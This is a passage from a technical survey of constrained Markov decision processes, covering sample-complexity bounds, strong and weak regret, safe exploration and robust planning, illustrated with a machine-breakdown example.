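Vaswani and colleagues eliminate the second factor of $|S|$ for discounted problems. For one fixed policy with expected future cost $V(s')$ from each next state, the model's error at a pair is

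$$\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big)V(s').$$

This is the difference between the average of $V$ over $N$ sampled next states and its expected value. The difference is a single number, however many next states there are, so an inequality like Hoeffding's applies to it directly. The computed policy is not fixed in advance, but with the grid of multipliers from the previous section, the predictions must be accurate for only a finite list of policies.

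The dependence on the horizon also needs care. $V$ can range from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to that range would require on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$ samples per pair. But the next state can't make a large difference to the future cost at every step of a run. The total cost of a run is itself at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which limits its variance, and that variance is the discounted sum of the contributions from single transitions. Inequalities that use the variance instead of the range save one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The number of samples for relaxed feasibility is then of order

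$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon^2}.$$

An ordinary MDP needs the same order of samples in the worst case. It is a CMDP whose constraint every policy satisfies, so no algorithm can improve on this order for CMDPs either.

The bound applies to the mixture policy that dual descent produces on the estimated model. For a policy computed by linear programming on the same model, the guarantee again includes $|S|^2$. Vaswani and colleagues leave open whether the smaller sample count holds for every solver.

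### The price of zero violation

For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues prove a bound of order

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)\,\xi^2\,\epsilon^2}.$$

The factor $1/\xi^2$ comes from tightening the threshold, as in the previous section. Suppose the learner uses the relaxed method with tolerance $e$ and a threshold of $d-e$, which makes the policy feasible. The lower threshold reduces the reward by at most $e/(\xi-e)$, and the method's own error reduces it by at most $e$ more. If $e=\xi\epsilon/3$, the total loss is less than $\epsilon$. But the learner has to reach an accuracy of $\xi\epsilon/3$ instead of $\epsilon$. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the error, so the learner needs $9/\xi^2$ times as many.

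In unnormalised totals, with error $\varepsilon$ and Slater gap $\zeta$, the same two bounds are

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the normalised gap $\xi=(1-\gamma)\zeta$ stays the same, a longer horizon raises both sample counts in the same proportion. The count for strict feasibility has a fifth power of $1-\gamma$ instead of a third only because it uses $\zeta$ rather than $\xi$, and the two additional factors convert one to the other.

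The method requires the Slater gap as an input. The learner can estimate the gap to within a factor of two using on the order of $|S||A|/((1-\gamma)\xi^2)$ additional samples, which is fewer than the main procedure needs.

No algorithm can avoid the extra factor in general. Vaswani and colleagues construct $|S||A|+1$ CMDPs with the same layout. One is a reference, and each of the others differs from it only in the probability of staying in one particular state after one particular action. A learner that samples any state-action pair too rarely may miss the only difference. Telling apart two probabilities that differ by $e$ takes on the order of $1/e^2$ trials, and in these CMDPs even a difference small enough to require the full number of samples changes which policies are both feasible and good. For discount factors close to one and small errors, the lower bound matches the upper bound up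 to logarithmic factors.

The machine's multiplier is 2.028 at thresholds of both 0.2 and 0.09, so lowering either threshold by $e$ and allowing for the method's error reduces the reward by about $3e$ in total. As long as $e$ is smaller than the gap, about nine times as many samples as for relaxed feasibility are enough for strict feasibility. The factor $1/\xi^2$ is much larger, about 73 at a threshold of 0.2 and about 18,000 at 0.09, because it describes problems in which tightening the limit reduces the reward by as much as the Slater gap permits.

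For long-run averages, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* also gives a strict bound with $1/(\xi^2\epsilon^2)$ samples per state-action pair. The bound replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$ with a constant that reflects how slowly the process settles down. The method solves a discounted problem with $1-\gamma$ proportional to $\xi\epsilon$, a sampling-based version of Altman's approximation of averages by discounted totals. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) achieves the corresponding finite-horizon sample counts without a generative model.

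### Several constraints

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) extends the primal-dual approach to $m$ constraints. Its sample count is proportional to $m$ for relaxed feasibility and to $m^3$ for strict feasibility, so going from one constraint to ten multiplies the count by 10 and 1,000, respectively. According to the paper, the Slater gap is hard to estimate in practice, but any positive lower bound on it can be used instead, though this requires more samples.

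One would expect a factor of $m$ from a grid of multipliers. If each multiplier can take $k$ values, the grid has $k^m$ points, and the logarithm of that number is $m\log k$. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues avoid the grid, and their sample bound grows only with $\log m$, but in exchange it grows with $|S|^2$.

The factor $m^3$ may be an artifact of the proof. The paper bounds the largest multiplier, so the sum of all $m$ multipliers could be $m$ times that bound. But the Slater gap also bounds their sum, as an earlier section showed. With that bound, the relaxed method with lowered thresholds, described above, would seem to need only a factor of $m$ for strict feasibility too.

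### Bounds that depend on the problem

The lower bound holds for the hardest problem at each accuracy, and which problem is hardest changes as the required error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For one fixed problem, the number of samples needed can grow more slowly. In *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, Jiang and Ye (2024) prove a relaxed bound that grows like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

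The method uses the corners of the linear program because there is a gap, $\Delta$, between the best corner and the others. Randomised policies in general have no clear gap between the best and the next best, since many are almost optimal. The algorithm first identifies which unknowns are positive and which constraints are active at one optimal corner. After that, it only has to solve a system of linear equations after each new round of samples and average the solutions. It also updates the remaining budget each round. If earlier solutions used too much of the budget, later ones use less, so the errors largely cancel in the average.

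The first stage is long when $\Delta$ is small. The three-speed machine from the previous section has two corners whose rewards differ by less than 0.002, so telling them apart takes many samples, even though choosing the wrong one would barely reduce the reward.

The other factors are also large. Without constraints, the bound in unnormalised totals is of order

$$\frac{|S|^4|A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\Delta}\cdot\frac{\log^2(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon},$$

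and constraints add a dependence on the condition number of the program's matrix, which measures how strongly its solutions react to small errors in the coefficients. For 20 states, 5 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\Delta=1$, this expression is smaller than the worst-case one only when the error is below about 0.00000004. Jiang and Ye are right that worst-case bounds can be overly conservative, but at any practical accuracy their own bound is larger for a problem of this size.

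### The numbers for a modest problem

The same 20 states and 5 actions make 100 state-action pairs. The table assumes a discount factor of 0.9 or a horizon of 10, one constraint, an error of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence. It gives total samples, first from the leading term alone and then with the logarithms and constants from the proofs.

| Guarantee | Leading term | With the proof's constants |
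|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, 2020 bound with $\lvert S\rvert^2$ | 200 million | 690 billion |
| Relaxed, 2022 bound with $\lvert S\rvert$ | 10 million | 3 trillion |
| Strict, 2022 bound, Slater gap of 0.1 | 1 billion | 870 quadrillion |

At a million simulated transitions per second, the samples in the last column would take about 8 days, 36 days and 28,000 years. The bound with the better leading term requires more samples here than the older one, because its constants outweigh the factor of 20 it saves. Computation would take additional time. For relaxed feasibility, the 2022 proof allows for about 500 billion rounds of dual descent, each of which solves an ordinary MDP.

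These sample counts suffice for every problem of this size, but most problems need far fewer. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues tested their algorithm on grids of 9 and 25 states, and it reached the optimal value. A second algorithm, which collected its data by acting in the grid, did consistently better with fewer samples. They think this is because it visits the important state-action pairs more often, whereas the plug-in method samples all pairs equally, including those that no good policy uses.

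They also suggest that such bounds could help determine whether a policy has had enough training for use. With constants this large, that seems unrealistic. The bounds are more useful for comparisons. For example, halving the error takes four times as many samples, and halving the Slater gap can also quadruple the number needed when no violation is allowed.

### Too many states to sample

Every worst-case sample count in this section is at least proportional to the number of states. An 8-by-8-pixel black-and-white image has $2^{64}$ possible values, about 18 quintillion. If each image is a separate state, collecting even one sample per state is infeasible. For an 84-by-84-pixel greyscale image with 256 levels, the number of possible values has almost 17,000 digits.

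Continuous state spaces have the same problem because they contain infinitely many states. A grid with 10 points for each of six variables has a million states. With 10 actions and the error and discount factor used in the table, the leading term for relaxed feasibility is a trillion samples, before accounting for the error from the grid.

The lower bounds rule out a better general method. If the states have nothing in common, samples from one carry no information about another, so a learner can do better only by assuming structure that connects the states. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025), for instance, studies CMDPs whose transition probabilities depend linearly on a limited number of known features, so each sample also helps to predict transitions from states with similar features. If the true probabilities do not have that form, the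 paper's guarantee no longer applies.

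## What can be guaranteed while the model is still being learned?

A learner that gathers its data by acting in the real system can reduce its average constraint violation per run towards zero, but it cannot avoid violations entirely unless it starts with a policy known to be safe. An operator who learns by running the real machine suffers the damage from every breakdown, whereas breakdowns in a simulator do no harm. The operator's choices also determine which data are collected, because running the machine slowly reveals nothing about how often it breaks at high speed.

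### Optimal in the long run

In *Adaptive control of constrained Markov chains*, Altman and Shwartz (1991) gave two adaptive policies for constrained problems with long-run average costs. Both policies estimate the transition probabilities while controlling the process, and Altman and Shwartz proved both optimal under mild conditions on structure and feasibility. They also derived an optimal adaptive policy for several queues that compete for service. A companion paper, *Adaptive control of constrained Markov chains: Criteria and policies* (1991), shows that if an adaptive policy converges to a stationary one, its long-run costs depend only on that limit, so learning need not worsen the long-run result.

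The learner needs enough data on every action to settle on the right policy. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020) say that early work of this kind combined occasional forced exploration with certainty equivalence, which means following the policy that would be optimal if the current estimates were correct.

Suppose the machine has a medium speed that earns 1.5 per step and breaks it with probability 0.2. Always running at medium speed would earn a long-run average of 1.25, compared with 1.1 from the best mix of slow and fast, and would keep the broken share at 0.167. But if the machine breaks in two of its first four medium steps, the estimated probability of breaking is 0.5, and medium looks as risky as fast for less reward. The plug-in policy then stops using medium, so the estimate never improves. An operator can keep testing medium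 by forcing it at working steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which gives 1,000 trials in a million working steps. The number of trials grows without limit while their share of all steps goes to zero, so the trials correct the estimate without lowering the long-run average.

The estimated problem can also be infeasible. Keeping the long-run broken share at or below 0.2 requires a breakdown probability of at most 0.25 per working step. In about 7 percent of cases, the slow speed breaks the machine at least three times in its first ten trials, so its estimated breakdown probability is 0.3 or more. If the estimates for the other speeds are even higher, no policy appears to meet the limit, and the operator has no plug-in policy to follow. Singh and colleagues point out that the estimated problem can stay infeasible for arbitrarily long periods.

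They also note that the early analysis assumes strict feasibility and gives no finite-time bound. An operator who exceeded the limit for ten years and followed the optimal policy from then on would still be optimal in the long-run sense.

### Regret, with and without cancellation

Regret measures what the learner loses along the way. Most of the theory divides learning into $K$ episodes, each a run of $H$ steps from the same starting state. The learner picks a policy $\pi_k$ before episode $k$ and updates its estimates afterwards. If $J_r$ and $J_i$ stand for expected totals over one episode, the two regrets that Efroni and colleagues define are

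$$R_r(K)=\sum_{k=1}^K\big[J_r^*-J_r(\pi_k)\big]_+,\qquad R_c(K)=\max_i\sum_{k=1}^K\big[J_i(\pi_k)-d_i\big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Later papers call these strong regrets. Weak regret leaves out the brackets, so a cheap episode can offset an expensive one. Either kind is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $K$, which means that the average per episode goes to zero.

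For example, suppose each episode is a fresh run of the machine, measured by the discounted totals used earlier, and the learner alternates between always-fast and always-slow. Always-fast exceeds the limit by 0.110, and always-slow stays 0.117 below it. After 1,000 episodes, the weak violation regret is −3.5, although 500 episodes broke the limit. The strong violation regret is 55 and grows by 0.110 every two episodes. If the learner chose always-fast in 51.6 percent of the episodes, the weak regrets for reward and violation would both be zero.

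Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, object that driving too carefully in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in the previous one. In strong regret, cautious episodes do not offset violations in others, so if the total violation is at most $R$, at most $R/\epsilon$ episodes can exceed a limit by $\epsilon$ or more. Both kinds of regret are still based on expected costs, so a single run of a feasible policy can exceed the limit without adding to either.

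### Optimism with confidence sets

Optimism is an alternative to forced exploration. The learner keeps a confidence set of transition models that fit the data so far and plans as if the most favourable one were true. After four trials of the medium speed, the set still includes models with a low breakdown probability, so an optimistic operator tries medium again. If breakdowns are frequent at that speed, the new data remove the favourable models from the set.

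A learner in a CMDP should choose a model and a policy together, so that the policy meets every limit in the chosen model. Optimism about reward alone does not work. Singh and colleagues give a two-state example in which a learner that is optimistic only about reward settles on the action with the highest reward and exceeds the cost limit forever.

OptCMDP, the main algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, does this before every episode, using the same kind of search that HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues use with a simulator. It also replaces each unknown cost with the lower end of its confidence interval. As long as the true model is in the confidence set, the search never underestimates what is achievable. The algorithm needs the true problem to be feasible, but it doesn't need the Slater condition.

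The search is an extended linear program. Suppose the fast breakdown probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the unknowns were the share $f$ of time spent running fast and the probability $p$ itself, the program would contain the product $pf$, which is not linear. The extended program uses the share $z$ of time in which the machine runs fast and then breaks, and requires

$$0.4\,f\ \le\ z\ \le\ 0.6\,f.$$

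Both inequalities are linear, and the ratio $z/f$ recovers the probability that the program chose.

In the machine example, the program chooses 0.4. If the true probability is 0.5, the operator exceeds the limit by 0.033, as with the optimistic estimate in an earlier section. With four times as much data, the interval is half as wide and the excess falls to 0.014. In general, the error after $k$ episodes is of order $1/\sqrt k$, and adding these errors over $K$ episodes gives about $2\sqrt K$. Efroni and colleagues prove strong regret of order $\sqrt K$ for both reward and violation, with a factor that grows with the horizon and the size of the problem. Ignoring that factor, the average violation per episode is about 0.02 after 10,000 episodes and 0.002 after a million.

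The program has on the order of $|S|^2|A|H$ unknowns, and the learner must solve it before every episode. A variant, OptCMDP-bonus, plans with the estimated transition probabilities and includes an exploration bonus for their uncertainty in the rewards and costs. This reduces the number of unknowns by a factor of $|S|$. The variant's regret has the same leading term, but the part that does not grow with $K$ is much larger.

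Efroni and colleagues also analyse optimistic versions of dual descent and the primal-dual method, which solve or evaluate ordinary MDPs instead of solving the large linear program. The regret bounds are again of order $\sqrt K$, but they cover only weak regret, and the proofs require the Slater condition. Efroni and colleagues doubt that a better analysis of the same algorithms would extend these bounds to strong regret. In the machine example, plain dual descent oscillates between always-fast and always-slow even when the model is exact, which supports their doubt.

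All of these results rely on episodes that return the process to its starting state. Singh and colleagues study one uninterrupted run of $T$ steps. They assume the same recurrence condition as the linear program for long-run averages, and they prove that the expected reward and cost regrets are at most of order $T^{2/3}$. Their cost regrets are signed totals, so steps below a cost limit can offset steps above it. Because the method uses confidence sets, it needs neither forced exploration nor strict feasibility. They also show that reward regret can be made arbitrarily small by allowing higher costs, so a low reward regret means little without the cost regrets.

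### Multiplier methods without cancellation

Whether a multiplier method could achieve sublinear strong regret remained an open question. In 2023, Müller and colleagues gave a partial answer with a dual method called OptAug-CMDP, which uses an augmented Lagrangian. In the notation of this reference, each round chooses the policy that maximises

$$J_r(\pi)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_i\big[\lambda_i+\eta\,(J_i(\pi)-d_i)\big]_+^2$$

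and then updates the multipliers as in dual descent. The squared term makes further violation more and more expensive, so the best response no longer jumps between extremes. For the machine with a known model, $\eta=10$ and an initial price of zero, the cost is 0.310 in the first round, 0.293 in the second and exactly 0.2 in the third, when the price has reached 2.028.

With an unknown model, the method achieves strong regret of order $\sqrt K$. Each round is harder than in dual descent, because maximising the squared expression is not an ordinary MDP. Müller and colleagues break it down into a series of MDPs that dynamic programming can solve. The learner also needs to know a strictly safe policy and a lower bound on its margin. It repeats this policy until it can confirm from the estimated model that the policy is safe. For 20 states, 5 actions, a horizon of 10 and a margin of 1 per episode,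 the proof's formula gives about 80 million such episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. This assumes that every state can follow every other and that the learner has to confirm half of the margin.

The 2024 method of Müller and colleagues needs no safe starting policy. It combines optimism with the regularised primal-dual updates described earlier, in which an entropy bonus and a penalty on large Lagrange multipliers damp the oscillation. It only has to evaluate a policy in each episode, so it is about as fast as the ordinary primal-dual method. The strong regrets for reward and violation are at most of order $K^{0.93}$. The step size and the cap on the multipliers depend on the Slater gap, so the learner still needs a lower bound on that gap.

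The exponent comes from a trade-off in choosing $\lambda_{\max}$, the cap on the Lagrange multipliers. If a policy violated a constraint noticeably, raising that constraint's multiplier to the cap would lower the Lagrangian a lot. This can't happen when the policy is nearly optimal for the regularised problem, so its violation is at most of order $1/\lambda_{\max}$. But the penalty on the multipliers adds an error of up to $\tau\lambda_{\max}$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the regularisation. With $\tau=K^{-1/7}$ and a cap proportional to $K^{1/14}$, both errors are of order $K^{-1/14}$, and adding up $K$ such errors gives $K^{13/14}$, or about $K^{0.93}$.

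This rate is very slow. After a million episodes, $K^{-1/14}$ is still 0.37, and it reaches 0.1 only after $10^{14}$ episodes. The result matters mainly because it proves that the violations of such an efficient method eventually vanish. Stradi and colleagues claimed optimal strong regret for a policy-optimisation method in 2025, so $K^{0.93}$ is not the best possible.

Müller and colleagues also tested the method on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, in which high rewards tended to come with poor safety. The unregularised method kept violating the constraint, while the oscillations of the regularised one faded. Changing the unregularised method's learning rate changed the speed of its oscillations but not their size. However, the researchers chose the settings for these tests by trial, and with the settings from the theorem, the benefit takes many episodes to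 appear.

### Guarantees for the final policy

The proof for the 2024 method also covers the last policy. Its error after $K$ episodes is of order $K^{-1/14}$, so getting a final policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum and of the limits takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-14}$ episodes. Tran and colleagues reduce this to $\epsilon^{-6}$ for finite problems. For $\epsilon=0.1$, that lowers the number of episodes from $10^{14}$ to $10^6$, ignoring constant factors.

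Most of the improvement comes from the cap on the multipliers. Tran and colleagues show that a fixed cap, about twice the usual bound on the multipliers times a logarithm of the number of actions, is always above the multipliers that solve the regularised problem. The cap then has no effect on the solution, and the violation is $\tau$ times the multiplier, as for the machine with regularised updates. The learner can therefore set $\tau$ proportional to $\epsilon$, whereas the earlier proof needed $\tau$ proportional to $\epsilon^2$ and a cap that grew like $1/\epsilon$.

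The rate is $\epsilon^{-6}$ when the learner reuses the data from all earlier episodes and $\epsilon^{-10}$ when it collects a fresh batch for each new policy. According to a comparison by Tran and colleagues, a 2026 method by Zuo and colleagues also reaches $\epsilon^{-6}$ in finite problems, and the known lower bound is $\epsilon^{-2}$. With exact policy updates, the bound contains $H^{16}/(\xi^6\epsilon^6)$, where $H$ is the horizon and $\xi$ is the Slater gap for a whole episode. For a horizon of 10, a gap of 1 and an error of 0.5, this expression alone is more than $10^{17}$.

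Unlike the 2024 result, the theorem also covers problems with too many states to list. In a linear CMDP, where rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in known features, the number of episodes needed depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. The learner estimates future reward and cost directly from the observed runs, without estimating transition probabilities. For general function classes, a measure of the class's complexity replaces the number of features. The class must then contain the exact one-step prediction for every bounded function of the next state, which is hard to verify for a real system.

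The policy is also a function of features, and if it cannot represent the ideal update exactly, an error remains. The final bound includes the cube root of this error, so an update error of 0.001 can contribute 0.1 times a factor that grows with the horizon. In a small synthetic test over 15,000 policy updates, the regularised method oscillated much less than the unregularised one.

An operator who cares about both the final policy and the episodes before it needs a theorem for each, because a guarantee for the final policy does not cover earlier episodes. Tran and colleagues point out that sublinear strong regret does not guarantee a good final policy, since a learner with few bad episodes could still stop on one of them.

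### What a known safe policy buys

Even a bound on strong regret allows some violations. Müller and colleagues explain that a learner in an unknown CMDP can identify an unsafe action only by trying it, so no algorithm can guarantee safety in every episode without further assumptions. The most common assumption is that the learner is given a strictly safe policy to start from. Their example is a race car that stays well inside the track, perhaps by driving very slowly.

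The operator can use the margin of such a policy to experiment. Suppose the operator knows that slow running breaks the machine with probability 0.1 but knows nothing about fast running. Even if fast running always breaks the machine, the operator can run fast in 19.7 percent of working steps without exceeding the limit of 0.2. After 185 fast steps, which takes about 940 working steps, the estimated probability that fast running breaks the machine is probably within 0.1 of the true value. If the estimate is 0.5, the operator can plan for 0.6 and raise the share of fast steps to 35.6 percent. More data bring the share closer to the optimum of 44.4 percent. The expected cost stays within the limit throughout, as long as the confidence interval contains the true probability.

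A learner that is pessimistic about costs assumes the highest plausible cost, so any policy it chooses is safe under the true model. It can still be optimistic about rewards, which gives it a reason to explore. OptPess-LP (2021) and DOPE ("doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration", 2022) work this way. Both rely on a known safe policy, because a pessimistic learner with little data may find no other policy that it can show to be safe.

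A smaller margin makes learning slower. With a threshold of 0.09, the operator could run fast in only about 1.1 percent of working steps at first, and collecting 185 fast steps would take about 17,000 working steps. With a threshold equal to the cost of always-slow, the operator could never try the fast speed. Having a safe policy is not enough by itself to keep within the limits during learning. OptAug-CMDP repeats the safe policy in a first phase, but then uses optimistic cost estimates and may violate the limits.

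Efroni and colleagues describe earlier algorithms that use a baseline policy in a similar way. These algorithms follow the baseline to build up a reserve, then use it to explore. They have strong guarantees at every point in time, but Efroni and colleagues consider them too cautious to perform well in practice.

### Learning without a transition model

Several CMDP algorithms, including that of Tran and colleagues, never estimate the transition probabilities, although each needs something else instead. The common claim that CMDP methods need a model is therefore false. It may come from Altman's linear program, which contains these probabilities.

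Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced Triple-Q, which needs neither a model nor a simulator. For every state, action and step, it stores a prediction $Q$ of the reward still to come and a prediction $C$ of the cost still to come. A single number $Z$, called a virtual queue, keeps track of past violations. Written for costs, the algorithm chooses the action that maximises

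$$Q_h(s,a)-\frac{Z}{\eta}\,C_h(s,a),$$

so $Z/\eta$ acts as the multiplier. After each step, it moves both predictions for the previous state and action towards what it has just observed plus the prediction for the current state and action. A bonus makes rarely tried actions look better. The algorithm thus learns expected totals directly, and it never has to know how likely each next state is.

The penalty on cost has to change slowly, because the predictions depend on the current policy and take time to adjust when it changes. Triple-Q therefore updates the queue $Z$, which sets the penalty, only once every $K^{0.6}$ episodes. Over a million episodes, that is about 250 updates, roughly one every 4,000 episodes. The queue grows when the average predicted cost is above a slightly lowered threshold and shrinks when it is below.

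Wei and colleagues prove that their algorithm, Triple-Q, has reward regret of order $K^{0.8}$ over $K$ episodes and zero constraint violation once $K is large enough. Both claims concern weak regret. Zero violation means that the total cost over all episodes is within the total budget, so many individual episodes may still exceed the limit. For 20 states, 5 actions, a horizon of 10 and a Slater gap of 1, the theorem requires more than $10^{57}$ episodes. Triple-Q does not need a model, but it assumes that the states and actions are finite, that each episode restarts the process, and that some policy is strictly safe, although the learner need not know which one.

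*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative model instead of known transition probabilities. Its algorithm works with the Lagrangian of the full linear program. The unknowns in this Lagrangian are the occupation measure, a value for each state and a multiplier for each constraint, and the transition probabilities appear only through the expected value of the next state. The value of one sampled next state is an unbiased estimate of that expectation, so the algorithm can take a gradient step without building a table of probabilities. It also tightens every constraint slightly. It returns the average of its occupation measures, and normalising that average gives a single stationary policy.

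Bai and colleagues report that on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples are enough to find a policy with zero constraint violation that loses at most $\epsilon$ of reward. They compare this with $1/\epsilon^5$ for Triple-Q. For $\epsilon=0.01$, these are ten thousand and ten billion. But the comparison favours their method, because a simulator lets it sample any state and action, whereas Triple-Q has to reach each state by acting. Wei and colleagues argue that for complex environments, building a perfect simulator is often as difficult as deriving the model. The zero-violation guarantee applies to the policy the algorithm returns at the end, since sampling takes place in the simulator and the real system never runs the intermediate policies.

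## Can a policy be planned against every plausible model?

An operator who cannot determine the breakdown probabilities exactly can still look for a policy that meets the limit under every model in a given set. If one model in the set is worst for both the reward and the costs, finding such a policy is no harder than solving an ordinary CMDP. If different models are worst for different quantities, the dual problem can give the wrong value, and even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard.

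Let the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contain every transition model that the operator considers possible. A robust CMDP asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_r(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_i(\pi,P)\le d_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Each minimum and maximum is taken separately, so the reward and the costs can be evaluated under different models. An optimistic learner such as OptCMDP plans with the most favourable model in its confidence set, whereas a robust planner uses the least favourable. Robust planning without constraints has been an active research area since the mid-2000s, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026).

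### Rectangular sets

To check a policy, the operator needs its highest expected cost over all models in the set. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that computing this number is NP-hard, even approximately, if the set has no special structure. Most papers therefore assume an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, in which the next-state probabilities for one state-action pair place no restriction on those for any other pair. For the machine, any possible breakdown probability when it runs slowly can then occur together with any possible one when it runs fast.

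Dynamic programming then works again. The highest expected discounted cost $V(s)$ from state $s$ under policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ is the set of possible next-state distributions for that pair. Since the choices for different pairs do not interfere, the worst distributions together form a single model that is worst from every state at once.

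But this independence can add models that never occur. Suppose the slow and fast breakdown probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6 in cold weather, and 0.15 and 0.5 in warm weather. If the operator plans against just these two cases, running fast with probability 0.356 meets the limit in both and earns at least 1.084. The smallest rectangular set containing both cases also includes the pair 0.15 and 0.6. To guard against that pair, the operator must lower the probability of running fast to 0.284, which earns only about 1.05 in either weather.

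An $s$-rectangular set avoids this problem because it requires independence only between states, so the probabilities for different actions in one state can depend on each other. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that each policy's worst-case value over such a set is still the fixed point of a robust Bellman equation. An $r$-rectangular set instead builds all transition probabilities from $r$ shared factors that vary independently. Neither kind of set is a special case of the other.

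### When one model is worst for everything

Now suppose the slow breakdown probability is exactly 0.1 and the fast one can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6. A breakdown earns nothing and adds to the broken time, so 0.6 is the worst case for both the reward and the cost under every policy. The robust problem is therefore the ordinary CMDP with a fast breakdown probability of 0.6. The best probability of running fast falls from 0.444 to 0.356, and the guaranteed reward is 1.084.

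If the true probability is 0.5, the robust policy earns 1.113, compared with 1.156 for the best policy for that model. The robust policy still earns slightly more than the 1.105 obtained by tightening the threshold to 0.175 in an earlier section. That threshold allowed for the error in the original policy's cost, but a policy that runs fast less often has a smaller error.

The guarantee also covers a machine whose fast breakdown probability drifts between 0.5 and 0.6 during a run, because a probability below 0.6 at any step only helps.

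### A two-state problem with a duality gap

In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues study a two-state problem in which no single model is worst for both the reward and the constraints. The process starts in $s_0$ and always moves from $s_1$ back to $s_0$. In $s_0$, action $a_0$ keeps it there, while $a_1$ keeps it there with probability $p$ and otherwise moves it to $s_1$. The controller knows only that $p$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

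Each step in $s_0$ earns a reward of 1. Each step in $s_1$ adds 1 to a separate total, whose expected value must be at least $\rho$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5, and the totals in this example are not multiplied by $1-\gamma$.

Let $q$ be the probability of choosing $a_1$ in $s_0$. The reward is lowest when $a_1$ moves the process most often, at $p=0.25$. The constraint total is lowest when $a_1$ moves it least often, at $p=0.75$. The two worst-case totals are

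$$R(q)=\frac{2}{1+0.375\,q},\qquad C(q)=\frac{0.25\,q}{1+0.125\,q}.$$

With $\rho=1/9$, the constraint requires $q\ge 8/17$, or about 0.471, and the best guaranteed reward is 1.700. The dual function reaches its minimum of 1.727 at a multiplier of $27/11$, so the duality gap is 0.027.

Ma and colleagues give a gap of $21/22$ between the primal and dual values for $\rho=1$, but no policy can meet that threshold. Always choosing $a_1$ guarantees a total of only $2/9$, and their formula for the required action probability gives 8, although a probability can't exceed 1. They also subtract the dual value from the primal one and get a positive number, but the primal value can't exceed the dual value in a feasible maximisation problem. Their theorem still holds because their formulas for the two values differ at every threshold between 0 and $2/9$.

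The gap arises because choosing a policy by coin toss at the start can now do better than any stationary policy. If the controller tosses a fair coin to choose between always playing $a_0$ and always playing $a_1$, the worst-case constraint total is exactly $1/9$ and the worst-case reward is 1.727, which equals the dual value. With one known model, some stationary policy would have the same occupation measure as this mixture. Here, the matching policy has $q=0.471$ if $p=0.75$ and $q=0.421$ if $p=0.25$, and the controller does not know which value of $p$ applies.

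Every model has its own polytope of occupation measures, and a policy corresponds to one point in each. A linear program can describe each polytope, but its constraints cannot ensure that all the points come from the same action probabilities, because these probabilities are ratios of the program's variables.

Ma and colleagues note that a primal-dual method could still converge to the best policy when the gap is positive, but the usual convergence proofs do not apply because they rely on a zero gap.

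### Allowing mixtures

The gap disappears if the controller may use mixture policies. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proves this under the Slater condition for mixtures of deterministic policies. The paper defines a mixture's worst-case total as the weighted average of its policies' separate worst-case totals, which makes both the reward and the constraints linear in the mixture weights.

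Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem, since the classical problem is to find a single policy that may randomise at each step. The difference matters in practice. In the two-state example, half of all runs would follow $a_0$ forever and add nothing to the constraint total.

A zero gap also doesn't make the problem easy to solve. In each round, the method of Zhang and colleagues must compute the best response to the current Lagrange multipliers. With one model, this is an ordinary MDP, in which dynamic programming compares actions by a single value that combines the reward with the weighted constraints. In the robust problem, the reward and each constraint have their own worst-case model, so no such single value exists. Zhang and colleagues prove that no dynamic programming update of the usual greedy kind can converge to the right target for every policy and every set of multipliers.

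They do solve one special case, in which an adversary chooses the next state with probability $\beta$ and the nominal model chooses it otherwise. They assume a fail state that the process can never leave and that adds nothing to the reward or the constraints. The adversary then always does the most harm by choosing the fail state. As with the machine, one model is worst for the reward and every constraint, and planning against it amounts to lowering the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\beta)$.

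The researchers tested this on a simulated racing car with limits on slow driving and on driving near the edge of the track. The baseline used a discount factor of 0.95, and the robust versions used 0.925 and 0.90. When the researchers changed the car's power, inertia, brakes or steering, the robust policies satisfied the constraints more often than the baseline. For some steering changes, they also earned more reward.

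### Replacing the price with a reward target

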